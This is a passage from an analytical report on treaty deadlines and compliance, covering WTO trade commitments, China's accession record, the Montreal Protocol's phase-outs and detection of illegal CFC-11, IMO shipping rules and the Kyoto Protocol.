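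Nobody is required to provide the help that Category C measures depend on. By June 2026, countries had reported a donor for 298 of the 1,144 measures and no donor for 153, and had carried out 33 with their own money. The WTO did not know whether the other 660 had a donor. UNCTAD reports that support for this kind of reform has fallen over the past five years. WTO's *Trade Facilitation Committee advances TFA review and discusses implementation support* (2026) reports that in October several groups of developing countries told the committee they were worried about the future of the agreement's own aid facility. The ozone treaty, by contrast, backed its grace periods with a dedicated fund.

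Countries that choose their own dates have a reason to choose late ones, because later dates are easier to meet. Suppose a customs service has an even chance of finishing its single window within four years and a 90% chance of finishing within seven. Half of similar services would miss a four-year deadline, but only a tenth would miss a seven-year one, even though none had worked any faster. Some might work more slowly because they had more time. The share of countries that meet their dates is therefore a poor measure of how quickly the agreement changed anything.

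Some members seem to have asked for more time than they needed, since 23 of them have carried out 159 measures early, by an average of 20 months. But these members reported finishing early when they could have said nothing until the deadline, so they were not simply using up the time. The design also brought in 162 of the WTO's 166 members. Each has ratified the agreement and accepted the full list of measures, although some will carry out parts of it only in the 2030s.

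### China's entry terms

China negotiated for fifteen years before it joined the WTO on 11 December 2001. Existing members could refuse to admit it, which let them demand more than they had asked of most developing countries. China agreed to deadlines for cutting tariffs, letting private and foreign firms import and export freely, and opening parts of its banking, insurance, telecommunications and distribution industries.

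China cut its tariffs largely on time. According to a 2018 Chinese government white paper, the average tariff fell from 15.3% in 2001 to 9.8% by 2010, when the last cuts took effect. Most of the reduction came by 2005. In its early annual reports to Congress on China's compliance, the Office of the US Trade Representative (USTR) also recorded that China was making the cuts on schedule. China gave firms the general right to import and export in July 2004, about five months early.

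Services were slower, and electronic payments are the clearest case. When a customer pays by card, a clearing network passes the details between the shop's bank and the customer's bank and works out what each owes. In China, a state-backed company called UnionPay did this for cards in renminbi, the national currency. The United States read China's entry terms as requiring China to admit foreign card networks by 11 December 2006. China did not, and it denied that its commitments covered clearing networks.

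The United States opened a WTO case in September 2010. In July 2012, a panel agreed that China had made a commitment on these services and was breaking it. Chinese rules required bank cards to carry UnionPay's logo and payment terminals to accept UnionPay cards, which put UnionPay's foreign rivals at a disadvantage. But the panel rejected the American claim that UnionPay had a legal monopoly on all domestic card payments in renminbi. Neither side appealed, and China agreed to comply by July 2013.

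China opened its bank card clearing market to foreign applicants only in 2015. Applicants needed one approval to prepare a business and another to start it. American Express obtained the first in 2018 and began operating in 2020 through a joint venture with a Chinese company. Mastercard obtained its first approval in 2020 and started in 2024. On 13 October 2026, Visa received permission to prepare, according to Xinhua's *China approves Visa subsidiary application to establish bank card clearing institution* (2026). It has a year to prepare and apply for its licence. Its business would be the first of this kind in China wholly owned by a foreign company, according to Yicai Global's *Visa Wins Approval to Set Up China's First Wholly Foreign-Owned Bank Card* (2026).

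By the time American Express started, Chinese consumers were paying for most everyday purchases by phone, through Alipay and WeChat Pay, so access to the card market was worth much less than it would have been in 2006. Delay can defeat the purpose of a step even if the government eventually takes it.

Officials could hold up foreign card networks by withholding approvals, as with Mexican trucks under NAFTA, whereas the tariff cuts needed no approval. Under WTO rules, a member that loses a case must change its conduct but owes nothing for the years in which it broke the rule. The United States took almost four years to bring its case and nearly two more to win it, and China paid no penalty for that time.

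### Who judged China's record?

According to the white paper, China had fulfilled its services commitments by 2007 and its goods commitments by 2010. USTR judges the record very differently. In a release on its 2024 report, USTR (2025) quotes then Trade Representative Katherine Tai as saying that after 23 years China "still embraces a state-directed, non-market approach". USTR's *2025 Report to Congress on China's WTO Compliance* (2026) still lists electronic payment services as a specific concern. Since 2023, China's commerce ministry, MOFCOM, has published yearly reports on American compliance, in which it accuses the United States of trade bullying and double standards in industrial policy.

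Both governments have a stake in the dispute, and they partly measure different things. China counts the laws it changed and the tariffs it cut. USTR also considers whether China became the market economy other members had expected, and the entry terms set no date for that. Both accounts cover the same promise on payments, and the panel's ruling and the dates of the licences support USTR there. The two accounts largely agree on tariffs.

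Dodge and Hochberg (2026) go further than USTR in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, arguing that China accepts the benefits of trade agreements while consistently avoiding the obligations, and that it would treat an AI agreement the same way. But China made its tariff cuts on schedule, even though they exposed Chinese producers to foreign competition. Its slow licensing of card networks fits Dodge and Hochberg's argument much better. China's record is therefore a stronger reason to distrust promises that depend on officials' discretion than to distrust all its promises.

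WTO members had tried to set up a neutral way to judge whether China kept its commitments. China's entry terms called for a special review every year for eight years and a final one in the tenth year. Sixteen WTO councils and committees would examine the commitments in their own fields and report to the General Council, which could make recommendations. China had to supply information in advance.

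The committees worked by consensus, and China was a member of each, so it could block any critical conclusion. Chinese officials said they had no duty to answer questions in writing. They often replied orally at the meeting, which left other delegations no time to check the answers. Most of the committees' reports did little more than record what each side had said. China also resented a procedure that applied to no other large member. The review let governments put detailed complaints on record, but the payments dispute progressed only after the United States used the ordinary dispute procedure.

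China's terms combined deep commitments with early dates, and by 2010 they had achieved more than a schedule of China's own choosing probably would have. The ambitious terms also led to years of delay in services and a long argument over what China had promised. As with the euro, members lost their strongest leverage, the power to refuse membership, before most of the steps were due.

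## Why were the ozone treaty's deadlines mostly kept?

The Montreal Protocol's deadlines also moved, but mostly to earlier dates. Governments adopted the treaty in 1987 to protect the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators, spray cans and plastic foam, drift up to that layer and release chlorine, which destroys ozone. The original text required rich countries to halve their use of CFCs by the late 1990s. Instead, all of them except Russia and some of its neighbours ended it almost completely by 1996, and developing countries reported doing the same by 2010. In 2018, scientists found from air samples that someone was again making large amounts of one CFC, which no government had reported.

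### Dates that moved forward

The treaty limits how much of each chemical a country produces and consumes. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports. The CFC baseline for rich countries is their 1986 level. For developing countries, it is their yearly average for 1995 to 1997, or 0.3 kg per person if that is lower.

| Rules | Cuts in CFC consumption from the baseline |
|---|---|
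| Rich countries, 1987 text | freeze in 1989, 20% in 1993, 50% in 1998 |
| Rich countries, as tightened in 1990 | 50% in 1995, 85% in 1997, 100% in 2000 |
| Rich countries, as tightened in 1992 | 75% in 1994, 100% in 1996 |
| Developing countries | freeze in 1999, 50% in 2005, 85% in 2007, 100% in 2010 |

Developing countries had to make each cut ten years after the date rich countries accepted in 1990. The faster timetable of 1992 never applied to them.

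The parties could tighten the dates quickly because the treaty lets them "adjust" the schedule for any chemical it already covers. An adjustment needs a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both rich and developing countries, though the parties have always agreed by consensus. It binds every party after about six months, without new ratification. The procedure let governments accept a modest first step in 1987 and go further once the science was clearer. In March 1988 an international panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer had already thinned over populated parts of the northern hemisphere.

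Adding a new chemical requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In 2016 the parties adopted the Kigali Amendment on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which had replaced CFCs in many products. HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases, though they do not destroy ozone. Ten years later, 176 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026).

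### Substitutes, trade limits and a fund

Rich countries had good reasons to give up CFCs even without a treaty. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated in 1988 that controls would cost the country about $21 billion and bring it about $1.4 trillion in benefits, mostly from preventing skin cancer deaths, even if no other country took part. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, announced that year that it would stop, and it was well placed to sell the replacements. Some users found the change cheaper than they had feared. Electronics companies, for example, had used CFCs to clean circuit boards but learned to use water instead or skip the cleaning.

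By Downs and colleagues' measure, the rich countries' commitments were therefore shallower than a 100% cut sounds, because many of these countries would have made large cuts anyway. The treaty still made those cuts easier, because a company could invest in substitutes knowing that its competitors abroad would have to switch by the same date.

Trade limits gave countries outside the treaty a reason to join. From 1990 parties could not import CFCs from those countries, and from 1993 they could not export CFCs to them. A country without its own CFC factory would have lost its supply by staying out, and one that exported refrigerators risked losing its customers. The Kigali Amendment has a similar ban on trade in HFCs, starting in 2033.

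China joined the treaty in 1991 and India in 1992, after rich countries agreed in 1990 to create the Multilateral Fund. The fund pays developing countries the extra cost of complying. If a refrigerator factory has to spend $3 million on new equipment that will save it $1 million in running costs, the fund can pay the other $2 million. A committee of seven rich and seven developing countries approves the projects. The fund also paid companies to stop producing. In 1999 it promised China $150 million to close its CFC factories in stages, and it released the money in yearly instalments as auditors confirmed the cuts.

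Poor countries therefore got money to help them comply as well as extra time, whereas the extensions to the WTO's patent deadlines came without such funding. Because the money was paid in instalments, rich countries could withhold some of it at every step. Almost every developing country was subject to the fund, the trade limits and the arrival of substitutes at the same time, so it is hard to separate their effects. The trade limits better explain why countries joined the treaty than why they met each deadline afterwards.

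The fund will have less new money over the next few years. The treaty's technical panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027 to 2029, allAfrica reported. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, of which $335 million is unspent money from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff, calls this adequate. The United States had argued that the previous budget was too high and that the fund would probably approve little more than half of it, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group. But if the technical panel is right, the new budget covers little more than half of what developing countries will need, even at the low end of its estimate.

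### How the parties handled Russia

The negotiators of the 1987 treaty ran out of time to agree on how to handle countries that broke its rules. *The Early Operation and Effectiveness of the Montreal Protocol's Non-Compliance Procedure* (Victor, 1996) describes how the United States proposed an elaborate procedure near the end of the talks, which some Europeans saw as a delaying tactic. Lawyers later worked out a procedure, and the parties adopted the final version in 1992.

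A case can start when another party complains, when the secretariat sees a problem in the reported figures, or when a government reports itself. Russia reported itself in 1995. Together with Belarus, Bulgaria, Poland and Ukraine, it told the other parties that it could not end its use of CFCs by January 1996 and asked for more time.

The case then goes to the Implementation Committee, which consists of two governments from each of five regions. The committee asks the country for an explanation and usually for a plan with yearly limits, then sends a recommendation to the annual meeting of all the parties. The parties can offer help, issue a caution or suspend some of the country's rights under the treaty, including the right to trade in the chemicals.

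In December 1995 the other parties adopted a decision, over Russia's objection, that supported aid for Russia but restricted its CFC exports to other former Soviet states. The aid came from the Global Environment Facility, an international fund that also helps countries too rich for the Multilateral Fund, and that would pay only if the committee approved each country's plan. Donor governments later added money to close the Russian factories, which stopped making CFCs in December 2000, almost five years late.

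Russia thus got its extension in return for accepting supervision and a limit on exports. This resembles the escape clause that Rosendorff and Milner recommend, which imposes a moderate burden on the country that uses it. The money probably mattered more than the committee's disapproval. Victor found that up to 1995 the committee on its own had directly influenced only countries that could comply fairly easily. When it questioned governments that had persistently failed to send data, half of them brought some figures to the meeting or sent them shortly before. A threat to cut off Mauritania's money from the Multilateral Fund brought almost immediate results.

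### The caseload in 2026

Reporting has improved since the early years, when only about half the parties had fully reported their consumption. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026), every party has reported for every year up to 2023, and only Armenia has not reported for 2024. But fewer parties now report on time, with 170 meeting the September deadline for 2024, compared with 190 for 2017.

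Most current cases involve HFCs or hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which harm ozone less than CFCs and were among their first replacements. In November 2025 the Ozone Secretariat counted sixteen parties with possible breaches (*Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure*, 2025). Governments have since resolved several cases by correcting their figures. Zambia, for instance, had counted refrigerant mixtures and their ingredients separately, and it checked its corrected total against customs records.

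Some of the corrections were just large enough to bring a country under its limit. The treaty measures HFCs in tonnes of carbon dioxide with the same warming effect. Eritrea's limit for 2024 was 169,249 tonnes, and it first reported 169,266 and then 169,245. Mozambique first reported 1,184,182 tonnes and then 652,110, which was half a per cent below its limit. Both corrections may be right, but a government whose first figure is over its limit has more reason to look for mistakes than one whose figure is under it.

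Other countries admitted exceeding their limits. Israel used 4.33 tonnes of HCFCs in 2024, weighted by their effect on ozone, against a limit of 1.60. It said it had lifted import limits for military and medical cooling systems during the war. Its use fell to 0.47 tonnes in 2025. Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, which exceeded its HFC limit in 2024, offered to comply by 2035. The parties rejected that date as far too late, and the government then proposed 2027. By August 2026, six developing countries had reported exceeding a limit in 2025, and none had explained why.

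North Korea is the only country whose rights the parties have suspended. It exceeded its HCFC limits repeatedly, though not by much. In 2024 its consumption was 1.4% over the limit and its production 21% over, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2025). In November 2025 the parties banned trade in HCFCs with North Korea. No party had reported exporting any there since 2021, so the ban probably had little effect. The government answered that its cuts had always depended on foreign equipment and technical help, which UN Security Council sanctions prevent, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the Implementation Committee under the Non-Compliance Procedure* (2026).

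This caseload mostly fits Chayes and Chayes's explanation of why countries fall short. Most of the countries are small or poor, several have had wars, and many cases involve bad records. But the procedure catches only breaches that governments report, so its cases are likely to involve confused governments more often than dishonest ones.

### Did producers inflate their baselines?

In the invented paint agreement, a government got a higher limit by encouraging companies to stock up during the baseline years. The ozone treaty gave some producers the same opportunity, because the parties chose future years for several baselines.

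| Chemicals and countries | Year of the decision | Baseline years |
|---|---|---|
| CFCs, rich countries | 1987 | 1986 |
| HCFCs, developing countries | 2007 | 2009–2010 |
| HFCs, most rich countries | 2016 | 2011–2013 |
| HFCs, most developing countries, including China | 2016 | 2020–2022 |
| HFCs, India, Pakistan, the Gulf states and a few others | 2016 | 2024–2026 |

Rich countries could not inflate their baselines for CFCs or HFCs because the baseline years had already passed. Developing countries' CFC baselines depended on future years, but a ceiling of 0.3 kg per person limited what a government could gain by inflating them. Developing countries' baselines for HCFCs and HFCs have no such ceiling.

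The best evidence of inflated baselines comes from China's HFC industry. Refrigerant makers there told investors that companies were expanding production and accepting very low prices from 2020 to 2022 to win a larger share of later government quotas. Their statements show the motive and the behaviour, but not how much of China's baseline was excess or whether officials encouraged it. HFC production and consumption in developing countries began to fall in 2023, the first year after the baseline period, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). A fall would be expected if companies had produced extra to gain quota, but they may also have been selling off stocks or facing weaker demand.

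Producers are only suspected of raising HCFC output to inflate the baseline. Output in developing countries was high in the baseline years, 2009 and 2010, but demand for air conditioners was also growing fast. Researchers have shown that makers of such chemicals do respond to accounting rules. Factories in Russia, for example, generated more of a waste gas when they could earn carbon credits for destroying it. For India and the others in the last row, the baseline period ends in December 2026, so nobody can yet compare output in those years with output afterward.

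Governments can also ask to change a baseline after it is set. Nigeria reported using 24.0 million tonnes of HFCs in 2024, against a limit of 15.2 million. The committee then recommended raising Nigeria's baseline to 25.0 million, which would put it in compliance. This doesn't prove that Nigeria gamed the system, because many poor countries kept bad records in the baseline years. Belize, for example, asked the committee to cut its baseline by 67% after finding that officials had converted units wrongly.

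The committee asks for invoices, customs papers or surveys before it agrees to change a country's baseline. It has turned down Armenia's request for a 56% increase at several meetings, and an independent check of Armenia's figures should be ready in 2027. Mali requested a 273.5% increase but could offer only signed statements from importers, because fighting has disrupted record-keeping there since 2012, and the committee asked for more evidence. Mali's requested baseline of about 1.49 million tonnes would still have been below the 1.77 million tonnes it reported for 2024 and the 1.57 million for 2025.

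The formula for HFC baselines may give countries more slack than any inflation of those baselines by producers. A developing country's baseline is its average HFC use in set years plus 65% of its HCFC baseline, which leaves it room to replace HCFCs with HFCs. Suppose a country used 60 units of HFCs a year and had an HCFC baseline of 100. Its HFC baseline would be 125, so a freeze at that level would let it double its use. The secretariat reports that almost all parties have met their first Kigali targets, but those targets required little of many developing countries. The demanding steps come later, with cuts of 80 to 85% by the mid-2040s.

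### Smugglers and strawberry growers

Different dates for rich and poor countries created a market for smugglers. After 1996 an American garage could no longer legally buy newly made CFCs to refill a car's air conditioner, while factories in Russia, China and India still made them cheaply. By 2005 illegal trade had reached an estimated 10 to 20% of legal trade, according to EIA (2025).

HFCs are now being smuggled too. European manufacturers estimated in 2022 that smuggled gas might make up as much as 30% of their market. They compete with the smugglers and so have a reason to estimate high, but a 2019 survey of car repair shops by the German state of Hesse found that about a quarter of the most common car refrigerant there was illegal. Every party must license imports and exports, but nobody checks how well the licences work. When the secretariat reviewed 100 national systems in 2025, only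 70 explicitly required a licence for exports, and only 25 were fully electronic and connected to customs.

Farmers openly obtained more time to stop using methyl bromide, a gas that kills pests in soil and stored food but also destroys ozone. Rich countries were supposed to stop using it by 2005, but the treaty allowed exemptions for "critical uses" that had no practical substitute. For 2005 the parties approved about 16,000 tonnes, much of it for American strawberry and tomato growers. The United States was allowed to use more than a third of its 1991 baseline, so the end date barely constrained some growers.

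But governments had to apply again for each year, and an expert committee checked whether a substitute had become available. The exemptions shrank steadily, and in 2025 only Canada had one, for 2.85 tonnes. An exemption that lapses unless someone justifies it again seems to work much better than a general extension of ten or more years. However, countries may still use methyl bromide without limit to treat goods for quarantine or before export, and they used about 8,000 tonnes for this in 2024.

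### The missing CFC-11

CFC-11 was the main gas manufacturers used to make insulating foam. Since 2010 every government has reported making almost none, except for permitted uses. Scientists at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) check such claims indirectly, by collecting air at about a dozen remote places around the world and measuring the trace gases in it.

They can work out emissions from these samples because they know roughly how fast sunlight destroys CFC-11 in the upper atmosphere. The air holds about 5.2 million tonnes, and about 100,000 tonnes break down each year. If the total falls by 45,000 tonnes in a year, then 55,000 tonnes of new gas must have entered the air. If it falls by only 32,000 tonnes, emissions must have been 68,000 tonnes.

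Some emissions were expected, because old foam and refrigerators leak for decades, but those leaks should have been shrinking. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions in 2014 to 2016 were about 13,000 tonnes a year higher than in 2002 to 2012, a rise of about 25%. Changes in air circulation could explain only part of the slower decline in atmospheric concentrations. The gap in concentrations between the northern and southern hemispheres had also widened, so the source was probably in the north.

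To find the source, another team used two stations much closer to industry, on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma. Instruments there take readings many times a day, and when a reading jumps, a weather model can trace where the air has been. Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues calculated in 2019 that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more per year in 2014 to 2017 than in 2008 to 2012, mainly in and around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. That increase was at least 40 to 60% of the worldwide rise, and nobody has located the rest.

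Investigators had meanwhile found Chinese foam companies that admitted using CFC-11 because it was cheaper and worked better than the legal alternative, an HCFC. China was phasing out HCFCs under the same treaty, and tighter quotas had raised their price. The HCFC schedule had therefore made it more profitable to break the CFC schedule, which China had officially completed eight years earlier.

China inspected more than a thousand companies, closed the illegal producers it found, and built new testing laboratories. Inspectors seized tiny amounts compared with what the scientists had measured. Even so, by 2019 global emissions had fallen by about a quarter, to roughly 52,000 tonnes, and eastern China's emissions had returned to their earlier level of about 5,000 tonnes. The timing suggests that publicity and inspections stopped most of the new production.

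The treaty's own system could not have detected the illegal CFC-11 production, because it adds up what governments declare, and neither the factories nor the Chinese government had declared any of it. As EIA points out, the Implementation Committee considers production above the limit only if a party has reported it. The parties never found China in breach over thousands of tonnes of unreported CFC-11, but they suspended North Korea's right to trade over a small excess it had reported itself.

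Air sampling also has weaknesses. In the Chinese case, it took about five years to show that emissions had risen and another year to trace the increase to a region. Sampling measures only gas that has escaped, so gas locked inside new foam hardly registers until it leaks out. Sampling cannot identify a factory either. Resolving the case required samples to show that something was wrong, investigators to learn which industry was involved, and a government willing to send inspectors.

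### What nobody measures

The two stations happened to be downwind of eastern China. South America, Africa, South Asia and the Middle East have far fewer monitoring stations, and a similar rise there could go unexplained for years. In November 2025 the parties asked the Ozone Secretariat to prepare for monitoring at new sites, with a budget of $100,000. In 2026 the Multilateral Fund set aside $9.25 million for three pilot monitoring projects and $1.8 million to help run three further stations.

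Legal production is another gap. Countries still produced almost 596,000 tonnes of phased-out chemicals in 2024, including 179,000 tonnes of CFCs. About 93% of the total was feedstock, which factories turn into other products such as plastics. The treaty exempts feedstock because its negotiators assumed very little would escape. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) notes that emissions of these chemicals have been larger than expected. The large legal trade in feedstock also makes smuggling easier, because smugglers need to divert only a small part of it.

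The largest known gap between reported and measured emissions is for HFC-23, a very strong greenhouse gas that factories produce as a by-product of making a common HCFC. The Kigali Amendment requires them to destroy it as far as practicable. Scientists estimated from air samples that the world emitted about 17,000 tonnes in 2019, several times what the reports implied. In November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share measurements voluntarily and asked for more analysis.

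EIA wants the parties to do much more. It points out that independent experts review countries' reports under the Paris climate agreement but not under the ozone treaty, and that the treaty's Implementation Committee meets behind closed doors. The parties promised to reconsider the non-compliance procedure by the end of 2003 and have not completed a review since. The secretariat stresses that countries have phased out 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances. EIA and the secretariat can both be right, because the treaty can succeed overall without catching every illegal tonne. But the 99.5% figure is based mainly on what governments declare.

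Reform has been slow, even for a treaty whose parties prefer consensus. In November 2025 the parties postponed decisions on feedstock and on stronger institutions, and a dispute over one region's seat on the Implementation Committee held up the meeting, according to IISD, a research institute that reports on environmental negotiations. They needed an extraordinary meeting the following July to fill the committee. In November 2026 they again failed to agree on stronger institutions, including voluntary tools. They also made no decision on regional air monitoring, because they could not agree on terms for host countries. A government that hosts a monitoring station may provide the first evidence against its own factories or a neighbour's.

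## Why did some shipping and climate deadlines hold while others moved?

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency that regulates international shipping, has set three timetables under much the same membership and procedures, with very different results. Its limit on sulphur in ship fuel took effect in 2020, as members had agreed in 2008. Its original deadlines for cleaning ballast water passed before the rules had legal force, and members replaced them with later ones, the last of which fell in 2024. Its Net-Zero Framework for greenhouse gases was due to enter into force in 2027, but members have still not adopted it.

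### The sulphur limit

Most large ships burn heavy fuel oil, the cheap residue left after refineries make petrol and diesel. Its sulphur pollutes the air and contributes to lung disease. In 2008 IMO members amended MARPOL, the main treaty on pollution from ships, to lower the maximum sulphur content of fuel. The limit was to fall from 4.5% to 3.5% in 2012 and to 0.5% in 2020, which left three quarters of the cut to the last step.

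The amendments also required a review, by 2018, of whether refineries could supply enough low-sulphur fuel. If they could not, members could defer the limit to 2025, according to the IMO. The 2020 date was already in the regulation, so it would stand unless members decided that ships could not comply. Governments that wanted a delay had to persuade other members that fuel would be too scarce, and they could gain at most five years.

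The review finished two years early. A study by the consultancy CE Delft predicted no fuel shortage, according to Ship Technology's *IMO's landmark ruling on shipping efficiency*. A rival study for shipping and oil associations predicted that refineries would fall short, and some governments worried about supply in their own regions, as the shipowners' association BIMCO noted in PortNews' *BIMCO responds to MEPC 70 decision on sulphur* (2016). Members still confirmed the 2020 date on 28 October 2016, in IMO's *Resolution MEPC.280(70)* (2016). Refiners and shipowners then had more than three years to invest with the date settled.

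Opponents tried again in October 2018. The Bahamas, Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Panama, where owners register much of the world's fleet, proposed an "experience-building phase". The United States supported the idea, but other members did not accept it. By then some American refiners had invested in cleaner fuel, and they lobbied their government to keep the date.

An inspector in port cannot easily prove what fuel a ship burned in mid-ocean. Since March 2020, members have therefore banned ships from carrying high-sulphur fuel for their own use unless they have equipment to clean their exhaust. The text of MARPOL published by Laws.Africa now covers fuel "used or carried for use", so a sample from the tank is enough to show a breach. Port officials in any member country may inspect a visiting ship, and they send evidence of illegal emissions to the country where the ship is registered,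 which must investigate.

The IMO recorded only 55 cases in 2020 in which ships could not find compliant fuel, out of a world fleet of more than 60,000. Crews and governments supplied those reports, so the count may be too low, but satellites provide an independent check. Sulphur from ship exhaust brightens the clouds above busy routes, leaving long streaks called ship tracks. Tianle Yuan of NASA and colleagues reported in 2022 that the number of tracks had fallen to a record low in 2020. The pandemic also reduced traffic, but not nearly enough to explain the fall.

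### Cleaner air, dirtier water

Shipowners could also comply by fitting a scrubber, which washes sulphur out of the exhaust and lets the ship keep burning high-sulphur fuel. MARPOL allows such "equivalent" methods if the ship's country of registration approves them. How much a scrubber saves depends on the price gap between the two fuels. If low-sulphur fuel costs $150 a tonne more, a ship that burns 10,000 tonnes a year saves $1.5 million a year, and a $3 million scrubber pays for itself in two years.

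Most scrubbers spray the exhaust with seawater, which becomes acidic and picks up metals and traces of oil before the ship pumps it back into the sea. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, estimated in 2021 that about 3,600 ships with scrubbers would discharge at least 10 billion tonnes of this water a year. Anna Lunde Hermansson of Chalmers University in Sweden and colleagues calculated in 2024 that about half of the ships with scrubbers had recovered the cost by the end of 2022. Several countries have since banned the discharge in their own waters.

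Scrubbers cut sulphur in the air, which was the purpose of the limit, so using them was not gaming in the sense of the textile quotas. But the members had measured success only by sulphur in the air. Owners chose the cheapest way to meet that measure, and although the deadline held in full, ports and coastal waters were left with a new problem.

### Ballast water

An empty ship takes in seawater to stay stable and pumps it out where it loads cargo, often far away. The water carries larvae, algae and bacteria, some of which become invasive. In 2004 IMO members adopted a convention that would require ships to treat the water on board. It set deadlines by ship size and age, and existing ships were due to comply by 2014 or 2016.

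The convention would enter into force a year after 30 states with 35% of the world's merchant tonnage had ratified it. More than 30 states had ratified it by 2012, but their combined tonnage was too low. Owners register ships in a few countries for tax and convenience, so a few governments had great influence over when it took effect. Panama alone had about 18% of the tonnage, and it joined only in October 2016, a month after Finland's ratification had brought the total just over 35%. The convention entered into force on 8 September 2017, after all the original dates had passed.

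Doubts about the equipment made governments slower to ratify. Manufacturers had to design systems that could kill organisms in thousands of tonnes of muddy or icy water within hours. Some systems that had passed the official tests performed badly at sea, and the United States required separate approval under its own rules. An owner who bought early could spend a million dollars or more on a system that then failed the final standard. Manufacturers also had little reason to improve systems that nobody had to buy yet. According to Bureau Veritas, a company that inspects and certifies ships, the IMO tightened its test guidelines in October 2016, at the same session where it confirmed the sulphur date.

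Members had meanwhile agreed that an existing ship would need the equipment at its first renewal survey after the convention entered into force. Renewal surveys are due every five years, so many owners gained almost five years by bringing theirs forward to just before the convention took effect on 8 September 2017. In July 2017 members agreed on a final schedule that spread most installations between September 2019 and 8 September 2024, and those dates did not change.

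The early dates failed because negotiators fixed the years for installing equipment, but the duty to install it began only when the agreement entered into force, and they left that date open. A deadline of "seven years after entry into force" could not have passed before the duty began, but it would have given governments even less reason to hurry.

### The Net-Zero Framework

In 2023 IMO members agreed to bring shipping's greenhouse gas emissions to net zero by or around 2050. The Net-Zero Framework was to put this into practice from 2028 with two yearly limits on emissions per unit of energy, one strict and one lenient. According to Dialogue Earth's *How countries failed to steer shipping to net zero*, a ship would pay $100 for each tonne of emissions between the two limits and $380 for each tonne above the lenient one. The money would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help poorer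 countries.

Members approved the draft in April 2025 by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. They planned to adopt it that October and bring it into force late in 2027, just before the first monitoring year. BIMCO (2025) called this a timeline "with no room for deviation".

The US government openly opposed the framework. In August, Secretary of State Marco Rubio and three other cabinet members announced that the United States would accept no environmental agreement that unfairly burdened it (Rubio, Lutnick and colleagues, 2025). In October, gCaptain reported, American officials threatened sanctions on officials, port bans, visa restrictions and fees for countries that supported the framework. President Trump called the plan a "global green new scam tax".

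On 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adopting the framework. Saudi Arabia then moved to adjourn for a year, and under the IMO's rules a vote on procedure comes first, according to *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation* by the campaign group Seas At Risk. The motion passed by 57 votes to 49. China, which had backed the framework in April, voted for the delay, while Greece, Cyprus, Japan and South Korea switched from support to abstention, according to MarineLink's *UN Shipping Agency Votes to Postpone Carbon Price Decision for a Year* (2025).

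American pressure probably decided that vote. The motion would have failed if five of the 57 had voted the other way, and delegates told Dialogue Earth that senior US officials had pressed the governments of several Pacific states to withdraw their support. In the first section's inequality, the threats made cooperating less attractive, whereas a treaty is normally meant to make refusing less attractive. But delegates from Dominica and Papua New Guinea also had their own concerns about higher food prices and how the fund would share out its money. A University College London research group had estimated that transport costs for traded goods could rise by about 5% in 2028 and by 20% or more in 2035.

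It is also unclear whether the framework would have passed if Brazil had got its vote. Adopting an amendment to MARPOL requires a two-thirds majority of the parties voting. Supporters cast 80% of the votes in April, but only 46% of members voting on the adjournment opposed it. Some who wanted a delay might have voted for the framework if forced to choose, and Seas At Risk thinks the United States turned to procedure because it expected to lose a vote on the framework itself.

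### A second year lost

The extraordinary session was due to resume on 4 December 2026. On 30 November, the IMO gave that day to its regular environment committee instead, after a working group failed to agree on a text, according to Ship & Bunker's *No Net-Zero Framework Vote This Week* (2026). Several delegations in the group argued that MARPOL's air pollution rules could not include compulsory payments. The committee finished with a three-page outline for a new legal text, which Secretary-General Arsenio Dominguez told members was "not agreed text", according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026).

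The new rules would enter into force in 2029, with a first compliance period from January 2030. Under the outline, the two limits would start as one and separate later, on a date not yet set. Companies could also meet their obligations by investing in cleaner shipping and keeping the returns. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) points out that this could reward firms for missing their targets. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that negotiators are also considering slower cuts in the first years and steeper ones afterwards, which would make the schedule more back-loaded as well as later.

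The United States was still threatening other governments. Laura DiBella, chair of the US Federal Maritime Commission, told the Financial Times she had warned countries with large ship registries of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original plan (MarineLink's *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal* (2026)). In November she had supported further talks, provided that any new plan was voluntary and included no carbon tax or IMO fund (Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026)). Her commission estimated that the framework would cost $53 billion to $265 billion a year.

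Dominguez gave a different reason for avoiding a vote, arguing that forcing a decision on a divided membership would make it harder to write the detailed rules and check compliance afterwards. That is a reasonable concern, since a fuel standard is of little use if major ship registries won't apply it. But World Resources Institute's *Another Delay at IMO Leaves Shipping Industry Without the Certainty It Needs* (2026) notes that during the delay owners keep ordering ships that will burn fossil fuels for decades, and those owners will have a reason to oppose strict limits later.

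### Kyoto and Paris

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 limited the average greenhouse gas emissions of rich and former communist countries for 2008 to 2012, usually relative to 1990. In *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol in the first commitment period* (2016), Igor Shishlov, Romain Morel and Valentin Bellassen checked the final figures and found that all 36 countries that took full part had complied. Nine, including Japan and Spain, had emitted more than their limit and covered the difference with allowances or credits from abroad, as the treaty permitted.

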